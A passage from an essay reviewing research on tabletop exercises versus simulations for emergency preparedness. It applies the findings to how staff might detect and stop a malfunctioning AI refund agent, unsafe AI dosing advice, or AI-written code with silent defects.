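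A few basic questions showed that plans for extra treatment sites were unworkable. One participant said the department had pop-up tents and beds but "we just don't have pop-up people to staff them". The available staff were also hard to count, because nurses and security officers who worked for several institutions would appear on more than one list.

Biddinger, Savoia and colleagues (2010), in *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, report similar problems, including unclear leadership and inadequate plans for a surge in patients. In an AI failure, the equivalents might be an IT manager and a head of customer service who each think the other can suspend the agent, or a supplier whose only listed contact left last year. Discussion is well suited to finding such problems because people hear each other's assumptions.

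Dausey and colleagues couldn't say how many departments had each problem, because the scenarios, facilitators and aims varied between exercises. They also note that people tire during a long exercise, which may make an organisation look worse at whatever comes late in the scenario. They didn't compare the flaws they found with those that emerged in a real outbreak, so the study can't show how many flaws the tabletops missed.

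The researchers thought that departments performed better in the later exercises. But no department took part twice, and the whole country was spending money on preparedness at the time. Better planning in general or a different mix of departments could explain the improvement.

### From feeling prepared to being prepared

A 2017 scoping review by Skryabina and colleagues covers several kinds of health emergency exercises. Participants commonly felt better prepared and understood their roles better, and organisations commonly found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies reported any long-term effect on working practices or on the response to a real emergency.

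Participants can feel more prepared after a tabletop without the organisation being more prepared. Suppose a shift supervisor at the retailer attends one and her confidence rises from 3 to 4 out of 5. This helps in a real failure only if her confidence reflects something she learned and she still remembers it months later. She also has to be at work when the failure happens, or have passed on what she learned to whoever is. Finally, her login has to let her suspend the agent, which doesn't depend on her confidence.

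Organisations often don't make the changes that exercises show are needed. Dausey and colleagues found fairly consistently that health departments identified gaps which earlier exercises or real events had already exposed. Nobody had fixed them, partly for lack of time and partly because people didn't know how. Participants may leave better informed and more confident while the organisation is no better prepared. The researchers responded by ending their exercises with an initial action plan for up to three priorities. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises*, an interview study, likewise concludes that exercises aren't enough without evaluation and follow-up.

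Participants' confidence can fall even when an exercise leads to better preparation. If a tabletop shows that nobody on the evening shift can suspend the agent, participants may leave feeling less prepared than when they arrived, yet the retailer will be better prepared if it then fixes the access rights. An easy scenario that everyone handles well could raise confidence without improving readiness. An organiser who judges exercises by how much confidence rises will therefore tend to prefer exercises that turn up the fewest problems. The retailer would learn more by checking three months later how many of the agreed fixes work.

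Confidence can still be useful, because a supervisor who is sure of her authority may act instead of waiting for a manager. In *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, the study of the terrorist attack, staff said that confidence gained from recent exercises had helped them change their usual practices during the response. But a supervisor can also be confident and wrong, and a questionnaire about confidence doesn't measure whether she is right.

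### The case for tabletops

Prashanth and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the shortage of behavioural evidence is a gap in evaluation and doesn't show that tabletops fail. Mass casualty incidents are rare and unpredictable, and it is hard to trace anyone's performance to one training session. If, for example, a hospital faced such an incident once every 20 years, researchers who followed 100 hospitals for a year would expect to see only five, probably too few to tell whether the hospitals that had held tabletops did better.

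Researchers can still use control groups, test participants again after six months or repeat a scenario with the same team without waiting for a disaster. Prashanth and colleagues suggest repeated scenarios and regular audits of how staff make decisions. Organisations that use AI may find exercises easier to evaluate, because small failures such as a wrong answer from a chatbot are probably common enough to measure whether staff report them sooner after an exercise.

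Prashanth and colleagues also argue that an evaluation should match the purpose of the exercise. If ambulance crews are practising a triage rule, scoring their accuracy may be enough, without proof that the whole service has improved. This is reasonable as long as the organisers don't claim that the exercise improved the whole service.

Another argument for tabletop exercises is their low cost, which lets an organisation cover more scenarios and include more people. The health departments in the RAND exercises contributed only their staff's time, and outside funders paid for the projects. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2025) found that simple simulations can bring many of the same learning benefits as full-scale exercises, with much less expense and disruption.

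Tabletops are also easy to repeat, especially with software. Vykopal and colleagues ran one exercise, about a lost mobile device, eight times for 108 students without an instructor. But fully automated exercises lose the facilitated discussion afterwards, where Vykopal and colleagues believe most of the learning happens. Few published studies use repetition, though it would let researchers see whether the same people improve.

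Finally, tabletops reach senior people. The participants in the RAND exercises included elected officials, policymakers and health care administrators, who can settle a dispute about authority or fund a missing post. They may be willing to spend an afternoon in a discussion but not a day in a simulation.

The case for tabletops is strongest when they are used to find disagreements. If two managers each say the other is responsible for suspending the agent, the retailer has a problem and doesn't need a controlled trial to show it. The retailer learns much less when the managers agree.

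## Studies that compare discussion with simulation directly

Few researchers have compared discussion with simulation directly. Some examined whether a simulation finds flaws that a discussion missed, and others examined which format teaches people more. The randomised trials all address teaching, although an organisation testing its readiness cares more about finding flaws. No published study appears to have run the same scenario in both formats with comparable teams and counted the flaws each team found.

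### Failure mode and effects analysis

Most of the research on finding flaws uses failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a structured discussion in which a team maps a process, lists how each step could fail and what would follow, and ranks the failures by severity and likelihood. Nobody carries out the process, so FMEA has the same basic limitation as a tabletop. It became common in the aerospace and car industries, and *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) dates its use in healthcare to the early 1990s.

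Many teams add a third score for how hard the failure is to detect, and multiply the three to get a risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

In *Prevent Safety Threats in New Construction through Integration of Simulation and FMEA*, Colman, Stone and colleagues (2019) scored each factor from 1 to 4, so the product could range from 1 to 64. They treated 48 or more as very high priority, 32 to 47 as high, 17 to 31 as medium and 16 or below as low.

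The detection score can reverse the ranking of two faults. In *Detecting the Failures Nobody Sees*, Roberts, Remy and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 equipment faults at a medical school's simulation centre in Barbados, scoring severity, frequency and detection out of 10. When a mannequin shut down, the session stopped and everyone noticed, so this fault scored 10 × 7 × 2 = 140. When the video system failed to record an exam, nobody knew until somebody asked for the recording. This fault was less severe and less frequent, but it scored 9 × 6 × 7 = 378 because it was harder to detect. In much the same way, a chatbot that is down is easier to notice than one that gives wrong answers.

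But a team sitting in a meeting room has to guess the detection score. Suppose the retailer's managers give wrong refunds 3 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 2 for detection on the four-point scale, because an alert exists. The product is 12, which is low priority. If a simulation then shows that the alert goes to a mailbox nobody reads in the evening, the detection score rises to 4 and the product to 24, which is medium. (These scores are invented.)

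Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) has well-known weaknesses. Shebl and colleagues had two hospital teams apply it to the use of the same two antibiotics, then checked the results in several ways. According to Roberts and colleagues, clinicians outside the teams pointed out failures that both teams had missed. Shebl and colleagues also questioned whether FMEA scores should be multiplied, since a severity of 4 isn't necessarily twice as bad as a severity of 2.

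The process map can limit which risks people think of. *Evaluating inputs of failure modes and effects analysis* (2019) followed an FMEA at a new British clinic for adults with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The map helped participants cover the whole service, but they kept to the steps it showed and were less likely to imagine new risks.

### Brainstorming first, then simulating

*Augmenting health care failure modes and effects analysis with simulation*, by Nielsen and colleagues (2014), comes closest to comparing discussion with simulation directly. Two Danish teams, each with members from several professions, brainstormed the weaknesses of a process connected with breech births and then simulated it. The researchers tried running the process straight through and stopping it between steps. Both teams found something new in the simulation that was relevant enough to analyse further,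 and the results didn't favour either way of running the simulation.

Roberts and colleagues cite the study by Nielsen and colleagues as showing that simulation revealed more failures than brainstorming, but the study's abstract gives no counts and concludes only that simulation "has a role" in failure analysis.

The main weakness of the design is that simulation always came second. If a process has 50 flaws and any session, of either kind, finds 60% of those still unknown, the first session finds 30 and the second finds 12 of the remaining 20. The second session would find those 12 even if it were just another brainstorm. It might find more if different people took part, given what Shebl and colleagues found when they showed the teams' work to outsiders.

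Holding the discussion first could also make simulation look less useful than it is, because the teams had already listed the obvious problems, some of which a simulation would have revealed too. So the number of extra findings, even if it were known, would not measure how much simulation finds on its own, or how much it finds that another discussion would miss.

The order of two exercises can make a big difference to their results. *Full-scale simulations to improve disaster preparedness in hospital pharmacies* reports on four Swiss hospital pharmacies that each held two simulations at least four months apart. On average they completed 69% of the expected actions in the first and 84% in the second, and the time needed to gather a crisis team fell from 23 minutes to 5. Both exercises were simulations, so the format can't explain the improvement. The pharmacies had practised, and after the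 first exercise three of them wrote disaster plans and the fourth improved its existing plan. If the first exercise had been a tabletop, someone might have credited the whole improvement to the change of format.

### Hospitals that combined the two

Colman and colleagues describe in more detail what planning can miss. Before a children's outpatient centre opened in Atlanta, they spent 12 months evaluating its processes and workflows. They then ran 31 simulations across 15 specialist clinics in the finished building and scored the problems with FMEA. Staff and observers identified 334 latent safety threats, 36 of them very high priority.

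Some of these problems were in areas the planners had already considered carefully. The centre had planned how to handle a patient whose condition suddenly worsened, but the simulations exposed new problems with calling for help and fetching equipment. The architects had used a standard size for examination rooms, which turned out to be too small for children with breathing tubes in their necks, who usually come with several carers. Hand sanitiser dispensers met legal height rules but were low enough for children to get sanitiser in their mouths.

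This is good evidence that a long period of planning leaves flaws behind, but weaker evidence that people had to simulate the work to find them. The simulations involved 150 participants and 151 observers, many of whom might have noticed that a room was too small just by walking into it. About 61% of the threats concerned the building or resources such as equipment and staff, and a company that runs an AI agent has few problems comparable to a badly placed dispenser. The roughly one-third of threats that concerned processes are more relevant.

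Hazwani, Hamam and colleagues (2024), in *Proactive patient safety*, used a similar method in a new 349-bed women's hospital in Riyadh. Teams chose what to test through brainstorming and interviews, then ran 34 scenarios, including a suspected baby abduction and a violent husband. The scenarios exposed broken communication devices, faulty lifts, missing equipment, and staff who misunderstood each other or didn't follow hospital policy. A group that included senior managers scored these threats, and the hospital dealt with more than 76% of them. The last six scenarios retested earlier problems before the hospital opened.

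The study had no discussion-only group, so it can't show how many of these problems a tabletop would have found. A discussion would be unlikely to reveal a faulty lift, but an ordinary maintenance check would. For an organisation that uses AI, the equivalent check is to log in as the evening supervisor and see whether the off switch works, which takes a few minutes and needs no scenario. Simulation is more useful for problems that appear only when several people and systems have to work together, such as an alert that reaches the right person at the same moment as ten complaints.

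The Riyadh hospital also fixed an unusually high proportion of the problems. *Resolving latent safety threats identified through in situ simulation* followed up 278 threats in 15 New Zealand hospitals and found that staff had resolved only 28% after three months. They resolved problems with equipment and layout more often than problems with teamwork or organisation. The Riyadh hospital's opening deadline and the presence of its senior managers probably helped.

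The project in the Atlanta emergency department, called TWISST (Translational Work Integrating Simulation and Systems Testing), shows why the number of threats can be misleading. Colman and Hebbar used FMEA to score the 41 threats that staff found there. Only two were very high priority, five were high and 23 were low. The misplaced board for chest compressions was one of the low ones. One of the most serious threats was less visible. Staff had no standard list of what to fetch before putting a breathing tube into a patient, so what they fetched varied and emergency supplies were not always at hand.

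TWISST also used simulation to try out corrections, which a discussion can't do. The staff repeated the same emergency with changes in place and looked for new problems the changes caused. The final changes included a cart for breathing equipment, a computer on wheels so that the doctor and the nurse keeping the record could stand together, and a blue circle on the floor to mark who should stay by the patient. Changes that dealt with 18 of the threats cost about $11,000 per room. The retailer could test a correction in the same way by sending the refund alert to a different person and running the failure again.

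### Trials of training

The randomised trials are better designed, but their results are mixed, and they measure what people learned rather than what the exercise revealed about their organisation.

Chumvanichaya, Yuksen and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of SIEVE, SORT, and START triage training effectiveness*, tested 83 paramedic students in Bangkok. All the students attended a 20-minute lecture on three triage methods. Then 41 spent 40 minutes in tabletop exercises in groups of four. The other 42 spent ten minutes learning to use a virtual-reality headset and 30 minutes sorting simulated casualties on their own. A week later, two experts scored every student on sorting ten actors who played casualties.

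Both groups improved on the written test. On the practical test, the clear difference was in SORT, a detailed method that uses breathing rate, blood pressure and level of consciousness. The virtual-reality group averaged 14.4 points for accuracy and the tabletop group 12.1.

However, the trial did not isolate the difference between discussion and action, because a student in virtual reality made every decision alone, while a student at a table could leave some to three others. Giving each tabletop student a separate set of paper casualties might have removed part of the gap. The experts also knew which training each student had received, and Chumvanichaya and others had developed the virtual-reality program.

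A smaller comparison had a similar result. *Training Nurses for Disasters*, a review, describes a 2022 study by Ghahremani and colleagues of 40 nursing students preparing for bioterrorism. Those who took part in a simulation retained more knowledge and had better practical skills than those who attended a traditional workshop.

Other results favour discussion or show no difference. Rashed, Cherukuri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Simulation versus Tabletop Exercises in Skill Development*, randomly assigned 64 emergency physicians to an hour of either simulation or tabletop training on mass-casualty incidents. The tabletop group's median score on the knowledge test was 71%, against 57% for the simulation group. The tabletop group also felt more comfortable afterwards, with a median of 5 out of 5 against 3, though the increase in comfort did not differ significantly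 between the groups. The physicians did not take part in a real or simulated response after the training, so the trial can't show which group would have done better in an emergency.

*Learning Outcomes of High-fidelity versus Table-Top Simulation in Undergraduate Emergency Medicine Education* (Offenbacher, Petti and colleagues, 2022) had the best design. Its 55 medical students each studied two topics with a computerised mannequin and two with a teddy bear as the patient. Half the groups used the mannequin for the topics that the other half studied with the teddy bear, so neither topic difficulty nor student ability could easily distort the result. The students averaged 7.3 out of 10 on the topics they had studied with the teddy bear and 7.0 on the others. Before the study, the researchers had decided to call the methods equivalent if the plausible range for the difference lay within one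 point either way. The range ran from 0.2 points in favour of the mannequin to 0.7 in favour of the teddy bear, which met this standard.

This is strong evidence that expensive equipment adds little when the aim is to teach facts. An organisation that wants its staff to know who may suspend an AI agent can reasonably tell them in a discussion and save money. But the students answered multiple-choice questions, and Offenbacher and colleagues say that the study can't show effects on clinical outcomes. The results may depend heavily on the kind of test. Tabletop training did as well as simulation or better on these two tests of knowledge, while practice in virtual reality did better when students had to examine people. There are too few trials to be sure of that pattern, but it would not be surprising if people did best on tests that resembled their training.

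Prashanth and colleagues point out that "tabletop" also covers very different activities. Of the 13 studies in their review, two had individuals rehearse a triage rule, seven taught teams to make decisions and four tested coordination between organisations. The Bangkok exercise was mainly about applying triage rules, and the teddy-bear sessions taught medical cases. A tabletop in which a retailer, its supplier and its lawyers discuss a runaway agent is much closer to the coordination exercises, a type none of these trials examined.

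### How much realism an exercise needs

The most serious challenge to elaborate simulations comes from Ratwatte and colleagues' review of 36 studies of hospital and emergency exercises published up to 2019. Six of the studies used the Emergo Train System or a similar one. In an Emergo exercise, whiteboards represent the accident site and the hospital departments, magnetic symbols represent staff and supplies, and paper figures represent casualties, each with its own injuries and treatment time. The other 30 studies covered full-scale exercises, functional exercises and live drills.

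The board exercises exposed gaps in plans and shortages of resources much as the live ones did, and also led organisations to revise their plans. In one board exercise based on a real incident, surgeons made almost the same decisions as in the original response. In one live drill, staff had trouble telling the actors from real patients, which put the real patients at risk. Some actors couldn't act out their injuries well enough and had to carry cards describing them, a method used in paper exercises.

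Until 2016, British hospitals could use Emergo to meet their duty to hold live exercises. A review by Ratwatte and colleagues suggests that a closer resemblance to a real emergency matters less than it seems, though they presume this resemblance is why people see live exercises as better.

Ratwatte and colleagues left out pure discussion exercises and compared two kinds of exercise in which participants have to act, so their result doesn't show that a tabletop would do as well. An Emergo team has to move a limited number of symbols while more casualties arrive. A surgeon who is treating one patient isn't available for the next, so the team can't just say that it would send more surgeons.

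Ratwatte and colleagues distinguish four types of fidelity, which help to explain the result. The last column applies them to the retailer.

| Type | What the exercise reproduces | Emergo exercise | Simulated refund failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | The place, with its noise and layout | Low: whiteboards | The evening shift's own office |
| Physical | Tools, equipment and casualties | Low: symbols and paper figures | A working copy of the refund system |
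| Functional | Whatever prompts people to act, such as messages and a running clock | High: casualties keep arriving and resources run out | Complaints come in while the agent keeps paying |
| Social | Contact between the people who would really be involved | High: staff from the relevant services | Someone has to reach the supplier by phone |

Emergo exercises keep the time pressure, the shortages and the right people, but drop nearly everything else. They still expose similar gaps, which suggests that acting under time pressure matters more than physical realism, though none of the studies tested this. The idea is plausible, and would be useful if true, because a running clock costs much less than a mock disaster. However, an Emergo exercise differs from a tabletop in its clock, its limited resources and its demand for definite decisions, and any of these could expose the gaps. Researchers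 could separate their effects by giving some tabletop teams a running clock and a fixed number of staff, and letting some simulation teams pause.

Boards and live exercises may also reveal different problems. None of the six board studies reported results on teamwork, or on command and coordination, whereas several of the live exercises did. Perhaps these problems didn't show up on the boards, or perhaps nobody looked for them. Some problems depended on people moving through real places. For example, contaminated casualties might have walked into clean parts of a hospital. Boards can't reproduce uncooperative or distressed people either, and the experiment by Violato and colleagues suggested that a distressed relative can change whether students challenge a senior doctor. Ratwatte and colleagues didn't assess the quality of the studies, and they warn that researchers may have published mainly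 the successes.

Realism is a different problem when simulating an AI failure because staff work mostly on screens. A test copy of the refund system may look exactly like the original, so the retailer can achieve physical fidelity at little cost. Other kinds of fidelity are more likely to be missing. The simulation would still be unrealistic if the supplier's engineer were waiting by the phone, or if staff had no customers to deal with in the meantime. If money is short, the retailer should probably spend it on keeping ordinary work going alongside the simulated failure.

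### The missing trial

A trial could settle much of this. Researchers would copy a system such as the retailer's refund desk and plant ten flaws in the copy and its documents. The mix of flaws shouldn't favour either method. Some should be ones that a simulation is likely to expose, such as a supervisor's login that can't suspend the agent, and others ones that a discussion is likely to expose, such as a contract that doesn't require the supplier to respond in the evening.

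The researchers would randomly assign teams with similar experience to four groups, and every team would face the same failure twice. One group would hold two tabletops, another would hold two simulations, and the other two would hold one of each, in opposite orders. Comparing the first sessions would show in which format teams find more problems when they start fresh. Comparing the second sessions of teams that began with a tabletop would show whether a simulation adds more than another discussion, which Nielsen and colleagues' design couldn't establish. Results from teams that began with a simulation would show what a discussion adds afterwards.

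Assessors who didn't know which format a team had used would check each flaw it reported, including any that the researchers hadn't planted. They would also count false alarms, since a long discussion can produce many groundless worries. The tabletop teams would estimate how long each stage of the response would take, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the times in the simulations.

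The trial would need roughly 60 teams, 30 in each format. This assumes that tabletop teams find 5 of the ten flaws on average and simulation teams find 6.5, with a standard deviation of 2, and that the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% threshold. Few companies have 60 refund desks, but a large call-centre operator has enough shifts to supply the teams, and several firms that use the same AI supplier could share the work.

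Finally, the researchers would have to record the staff time spent preparing and running each exercise. If a simulation found 6.5 flaws in 60 hours of staff time and a tabletop found 5 in 20, the retailer could hold three tabletops in the time needed for one simulation. The better choice would depend on how many new flaws the second and third tabletops found, and on whether the flaws that only the simulation exposed were the serious ones.

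## Simulator experiments with pilots, physicians and programmers

Nobody has run that trial, but researchers have used simulators to study two difficulties that tabletop exercises usually leave out. Experiments with pilots have measured how surprise affects people who know how to handle an emergency. In experiments with physicians and programmers, an AI system produced both good and bad work, and participants had to tell the two apart.

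### The same emergency with and without warning

In 2013, Casner, Geven and Williams put 18 airline pilots through three abnormal events twice, once in the form the pilots had rehearsed in training and once unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar versions, but their responses to the unexpected versions were less appropriate and varied greatly from pilot to pilot. An airline that had tested only the familiar versions would have concluded that all the pilots were ready for these events.

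Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, point out that the earlier researchers didn't report checking whether the unexpected events had surprised anyone. Their experiment included this check and focused on one emergency, an aerodynamic stall. In a stall, the wings lose lift, typically because the aircraft is flying too slowly with its nose too high.

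Twenty airline pilots attended a briefing on the standard recovery procedure and practised eight recoveries from stalls and other upsets. Each then faced the same stall twice, once expected and once as a surprise, in an order that varied between pilots. For the expected stall, the researchers told the pilot it would come when the aircraft crossed a landmark. For the surprise stall, they had led him to believe that the next part of the session was about illusions of motion. Just before it began, they asked him to rate how sick he felt on a scale beside the throttle, so that he was looking away from his instruments. The table shows how many of the 20 pilots carried out each step of the recovery properly.

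| Step | With warning | By surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Switching off the automatic throttle early | 11 | 6 |
| Pushing the nose down before making other large control movements | 16 | 6 |
| Keeping the nose down enough to prevent further stall warnings | 10 | 5 |
| Using the trim, a control that helps to hold the nose down | 9 | 3 |

Pilots completed an average of 2.3 of the four steps with warning and 1.0 without. Their average time to first response was 2.0 seconds with warning and 4.1 without. Landman and colleagues acknowledge that some of that delay arose because the pilots were looking elsewhere. Kinney (2018), in *Physiological Arousal, Information Processing, Performance and Expertise in Expected and Unexpected Abnormal Flight Events*, objects that the distraction could explain the errors too. This criticism is fair if the aim is to isolate the effect of surprise, but it matters less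 to an organisation preparing for an AI failure, because its staff will usually be busy with something else when the failure starts.

All the pilots recovered from both stalls, losing an average of 1,693 feet when surprised and 1,508 feet when warned. An evaluator who looked only at the outcome would therefore have reported a modest decline in performance, rather than the collapse that a checklist would have shown. Many pilots also missed steps when warned, and the researchers can't rule out that fully proficient pilots would have coped with the surprise.

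Panic doesn't seem to explain the errors. The pilots' ratings of their surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 out of 10, but their anxiety ratings didn't rise significantly. Landman and colleagues suggest that people interpret events through a "frame", a set of expectations about which information matters and which procedure applies. When the frame is wrong, they have to replace it before they can use what they know. The retailer's evening shift could have the same difficulty even if everyone stayed calm. If staff have spent the week dealing with dishonest customers, they may read the first strange refunds as more fraud and check the customers instead of the agent.

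Experience may offer less protection than managers expect. Kinney tested university students, private pilots and commercial pilots with engine failures and stalls. Performance was worse when the event was unexpected, and it didn't differ significantly between levels of expertise. This is a reason to include senior staff in unannounced exercises rather than assume they would cope, though it doesn't prove that experience is useless.

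*Startle Effect Management*, a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for the European aviation regulator, distinguishes surprise from startle. Startle is a reflex triggered by something sudden and intense, such as a loud bang. Surprise comes from a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, and can occur when an expected event doesn't happen. Kinney cites an analysis of voluntary American safety reports that found 902 cases of surprise and 134 of startle. AI failures probably cause surprise far more often than startle, since errors such as a chatbot's wrong answers involve no sudden, intense stimulus. An exercise that opens with a siren would therefore reproduce the less relevant reaction.

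Surprise is also hard to study afterwards. NLR cites research by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showing that once people know what happened, they underestimate how surprising it was, and adds that professionals may be embarrassed to admit surprise. A supervisor who took 20 minutes to suspect the refund agent may sincerely say in the debriefing that something had seemed wrong from the start. Observers can guard against this by noting what people say and do at the time, such as which cause a supervisor gives when she first describes the problem to a colleague.

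### Practising for failures that vary

If surprise disrupts a rehearsed response, less predictable rehearsal might help. Dutch researchers tested this idea with 20 airline pilots in a simulator at Delft. All spent about half an hour practising with engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar type of aircraft. The researchers told ten of them what would fail and how to respond, then repeated the same failure several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong. They faced the failures in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the side affected, and learned the cause and the remedy only after the first attempt in each pair of runs.

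The pilots in the unpredictable programme took longer to identify the failures during practice, so an instructor judging by those sessions would probably have preferred the predictable programme. Both groups then faced a new situation at a different airport, where one engine lost much of its power and the rudder later became largely ineffective. Nine of the ten pilots from the unpredictable programme landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten from the predictable one. Four pilots in the predictable group lost control in the air.

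The two groups did about equally well in another test, in which the airspeed indicator gave false readings, a fault unrelated to the ones they had practised. Unpredictable practice seems to have taught the pilots how uneven thrust affects an aircraft, without making them better at handling surprises in general. The tests also followed soon after the practice, so the experiment didn't measure how long the benefit lasts. With only ten pilots in each group, the true difference could be much smaller than nine against two.

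This matters for organisations that repeat exercises and track their scores. If the retailer simulates the same refund fault every quarter, its staff will probably respond faster each time. Some of that improvement may be useful, such as knowing how to suspend the agent, but staff may also learn that a burst of small refunds means an exercise. Exercises would be more informative if the symptoms changed while the task stayed the same, which is to trace the trouble to the agent and stop it. The agent might refuse valid refunds in one exercise and pay the right amounts to the wrong accounts in another.

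Pilots can learn to deal with surprise to some extent. NLR and the airline KLM developed a short technique for pilots to use after an unexpected event and tried it with 40 volunteers. Those who applied it were better at collecting information, and a classroom session followed by simulator coaching worked better than the classroom session alone. That is mildly encouraging for simulation, although the pilots who had both also received more training. The evaluators had helped to design the technique, and they thought pilots would need more repetition for it to last.

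### Physicians and unsafe AI advice

An AI system's bad advice can also mislead people by sounding as confident as its good advice. People who rely on the system too much may accept a recommendation without looking for evidence against it, which researchers call automation bias.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), Festor, Nagendran and colleagues tested this with 38 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite in London. Each physician saw six simulated patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The room had a mannequin to examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. After assessing the patient, the physician chose the next hour's doses of intravenous fluid and a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. A screen then showed an AI system's recommended doses, with four kinds of explanation,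 and the physician could revise the prescription.

The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI system. In two of the six cases, the recommendations called for far too much or too little of one or both treatments. The first case always had a safe recommendation, so that the physicians would begin with some trust in the system. They had also heard that the system had performed well on past data but had not yet been evaluated in live use.

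Of the 228 trials, 152 had a safe recommendation and 76 an unsafe one. Physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. So they could usually tell the difference, but they would have let about one in six unsafe recommendations go ahead.

Physicians could also ask for a senior colleague's opinion, or for a second opinion if they were senior themselves. If such requests count as catching the error, the figure for unsafe recommendations rises from 83% to 92%. The paper's abstract compares this 92% with 29% for safe recommendations, but the 29% excludes these requests, which physicians also made after 36% of safe recommendations.

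Counting a request for another opinion as a success also assumes that a senior colleague is free, arrives before the dose does harm and recognises the error. The experiment tested none of this. Physicians with less than five years' experience in intensive care asked for another opinion in 70% of cases, while the others did so in 28%. The 92% may therefore be too high for a night shift on which junior physicians have nobody to ask.

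The AI system influenced even the physicians' own prescriptions. They changed their doses in 46% of trials after seeing its recommendation. Festor and colleagues measured the strength of this influence as follows:

influence = (final dose − initial dose) / (recommended dose − initial dose)

Suppose a physician first chooses 100 millilitres of fluid an hour, the system recommends 500, and the physician settles on 180. The physician has moved 80 of the 400 millilitres towards the recommendation, so the influence is 0.2, where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it completely. The researchers found that influence did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations. A physician could therefore say that the system should be stopped and still move partway towards its dose. An exercise that records only whether staff stopped a faulty system would miss this influence.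 However, the physicians whom unsafe advice influenced most tended to ask for a second opinion, which provided some protection.

Each physician had two unsafe cases, and in one of them the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians (5%), both junior, switched from stopping an unsafe recommendation to accepting it. This is reassuring about pressure from a nurse, but physicians may find it harder to resist a consultant who tells them to trust the system. In the breathing-tube experiment by Violato and colleagues, many students failed to challenge a senior doctor, which suggests that rank could matter a good deal.

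### What "stopping" the AI meant

The researchers asked each physician whether they would stop the recommended treatment if it were about to be administered automatically, but no physician actually had to stop one. The main result is therefore a stated intention, which is an imperfect guide to behaviour. The mannequin and monitor gave the experiment high physical fidelity, one of the four types that Ratwatte and colleagues distinguish, but it lacked much of the functional type, such as a running clock.

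The physicians were under no time pressure. They had about seven minutes per patient, and nobody else needed their attention. On a real ward, a physician might glance at the recommendation between two other emergencies. Asking the physicians whether they would stop the system also suggested to them that it might need stopping.

Festor and colleagues chose doses that most specialists would regard as clearly inappropriate, and they acknowledge that this could make physicians look better at stopping unsafe advice than they are. A dose that is wrong by a smaller amount, or wrong only for a patient with an unusual condition, would be harder to notice. The recommendations were also unsafe a third of the time, a rate that a hospital would be unlikely to tolerate. Physicians who see one error in several hundred recommendations would probably be less alert.

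Finally, every physician chose a dose before seeing the AI system's recommendation. Having their own dose to compare it with may have helped them notice the errors. In ordinary use, the recommendation may be the first number a busy physician sees. Hospitals could require physicians to write down their own dose first, but it would take a further experiment to show how much that helps and whether staff would keep doing it.

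Some of these limitations don't apply to simulation in general, and a few changes would turn the question into a behavioural test. The researchers could connect the imaginary AI system to a training pump that starts changing the dose after 60 seconds unless somebody presses a button. Other patients' alarms could sound in the meantime. Observers would record whether the physician found the button, how long it took, and what happened when a physician phoned for senior help and nobody answered.

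### Where the physicians looked

Glasses successfully tracked the eye movements of 19 of the 38 physicians. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used the recordings to study what drew the physicians' attention. They counted fixations, moments when the eyes rest on one spot. Physicians averaged 962 fixations on the AI screen when the recommendation was unsafe and 704 when it was safe.

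Nearly all of the extra attention went to the recommendation. Fixations on the explanations rose only from 75 to 94, a difference that could be due to chance. The physicians also did not look significantly more at the chart, monitor or mannequin after an unsafe recommendation. They apparently noticed that the dose was odd without investigating why the system had suggested it, which experienced physicians can do because an extreme dose looks wrong to them.

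The result is weak evidence against explanations in general. With only 19 physicians, the study could easily have missed a real difference, as Nagendran and colleagues say. The explanations for a patient were also identical whether the recommendation was safe or unsafe, so they could not have revealed the error as a good explanation might. But the physicians' own opinions would have been a poor substitute for the recordings. On average they rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of each type didn't correlate with how much they had looked at it. Organisers who ask staff after an exercise which dashboard or alert helped them should treat the answers with caution.

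### Programmers and code that passed its checks

Errors that don't look wrong are a harder test. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied them with 36 people who could program in Python and used an AI agent to write short pieces of code. Each participant completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, the agent produced one correct program, one with a silent defect and one with a visible failure.

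Participants could hand over the code only after it passed automatic checks. Code with a silent defect passed, while code with a visible failure was rejected with a comment that pointed to the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. Participants could read and edit the code, test it with their own examples and question the agent.

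In one task, the agent had to calculate what a customer owed from a list of charges and refunds. The defective program ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero, but rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error.

Unlike the physicians, the programmers actually handed over the work or fixed it. They readily identified the visible failures but resolved only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%). Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far the participants got with each silent defect.

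| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Received a defective program that passed the checks | 71 |
| Did some further checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, for a total of 28. The most common failure was checking something that wasn't relevant to the defect. Many participants reran an existing example or asked the agent whether its code was right. Participants would have satisfied a rule that staff must "review" an AI system's output in nearly every case, but most of the defects would still have got through. In five cases, the participant had evidence of the defect on the screen and didn't recognise it.

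Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their success. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence in the finished program at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, but only when the researchers compared them with the same person's ratings on other tasks.

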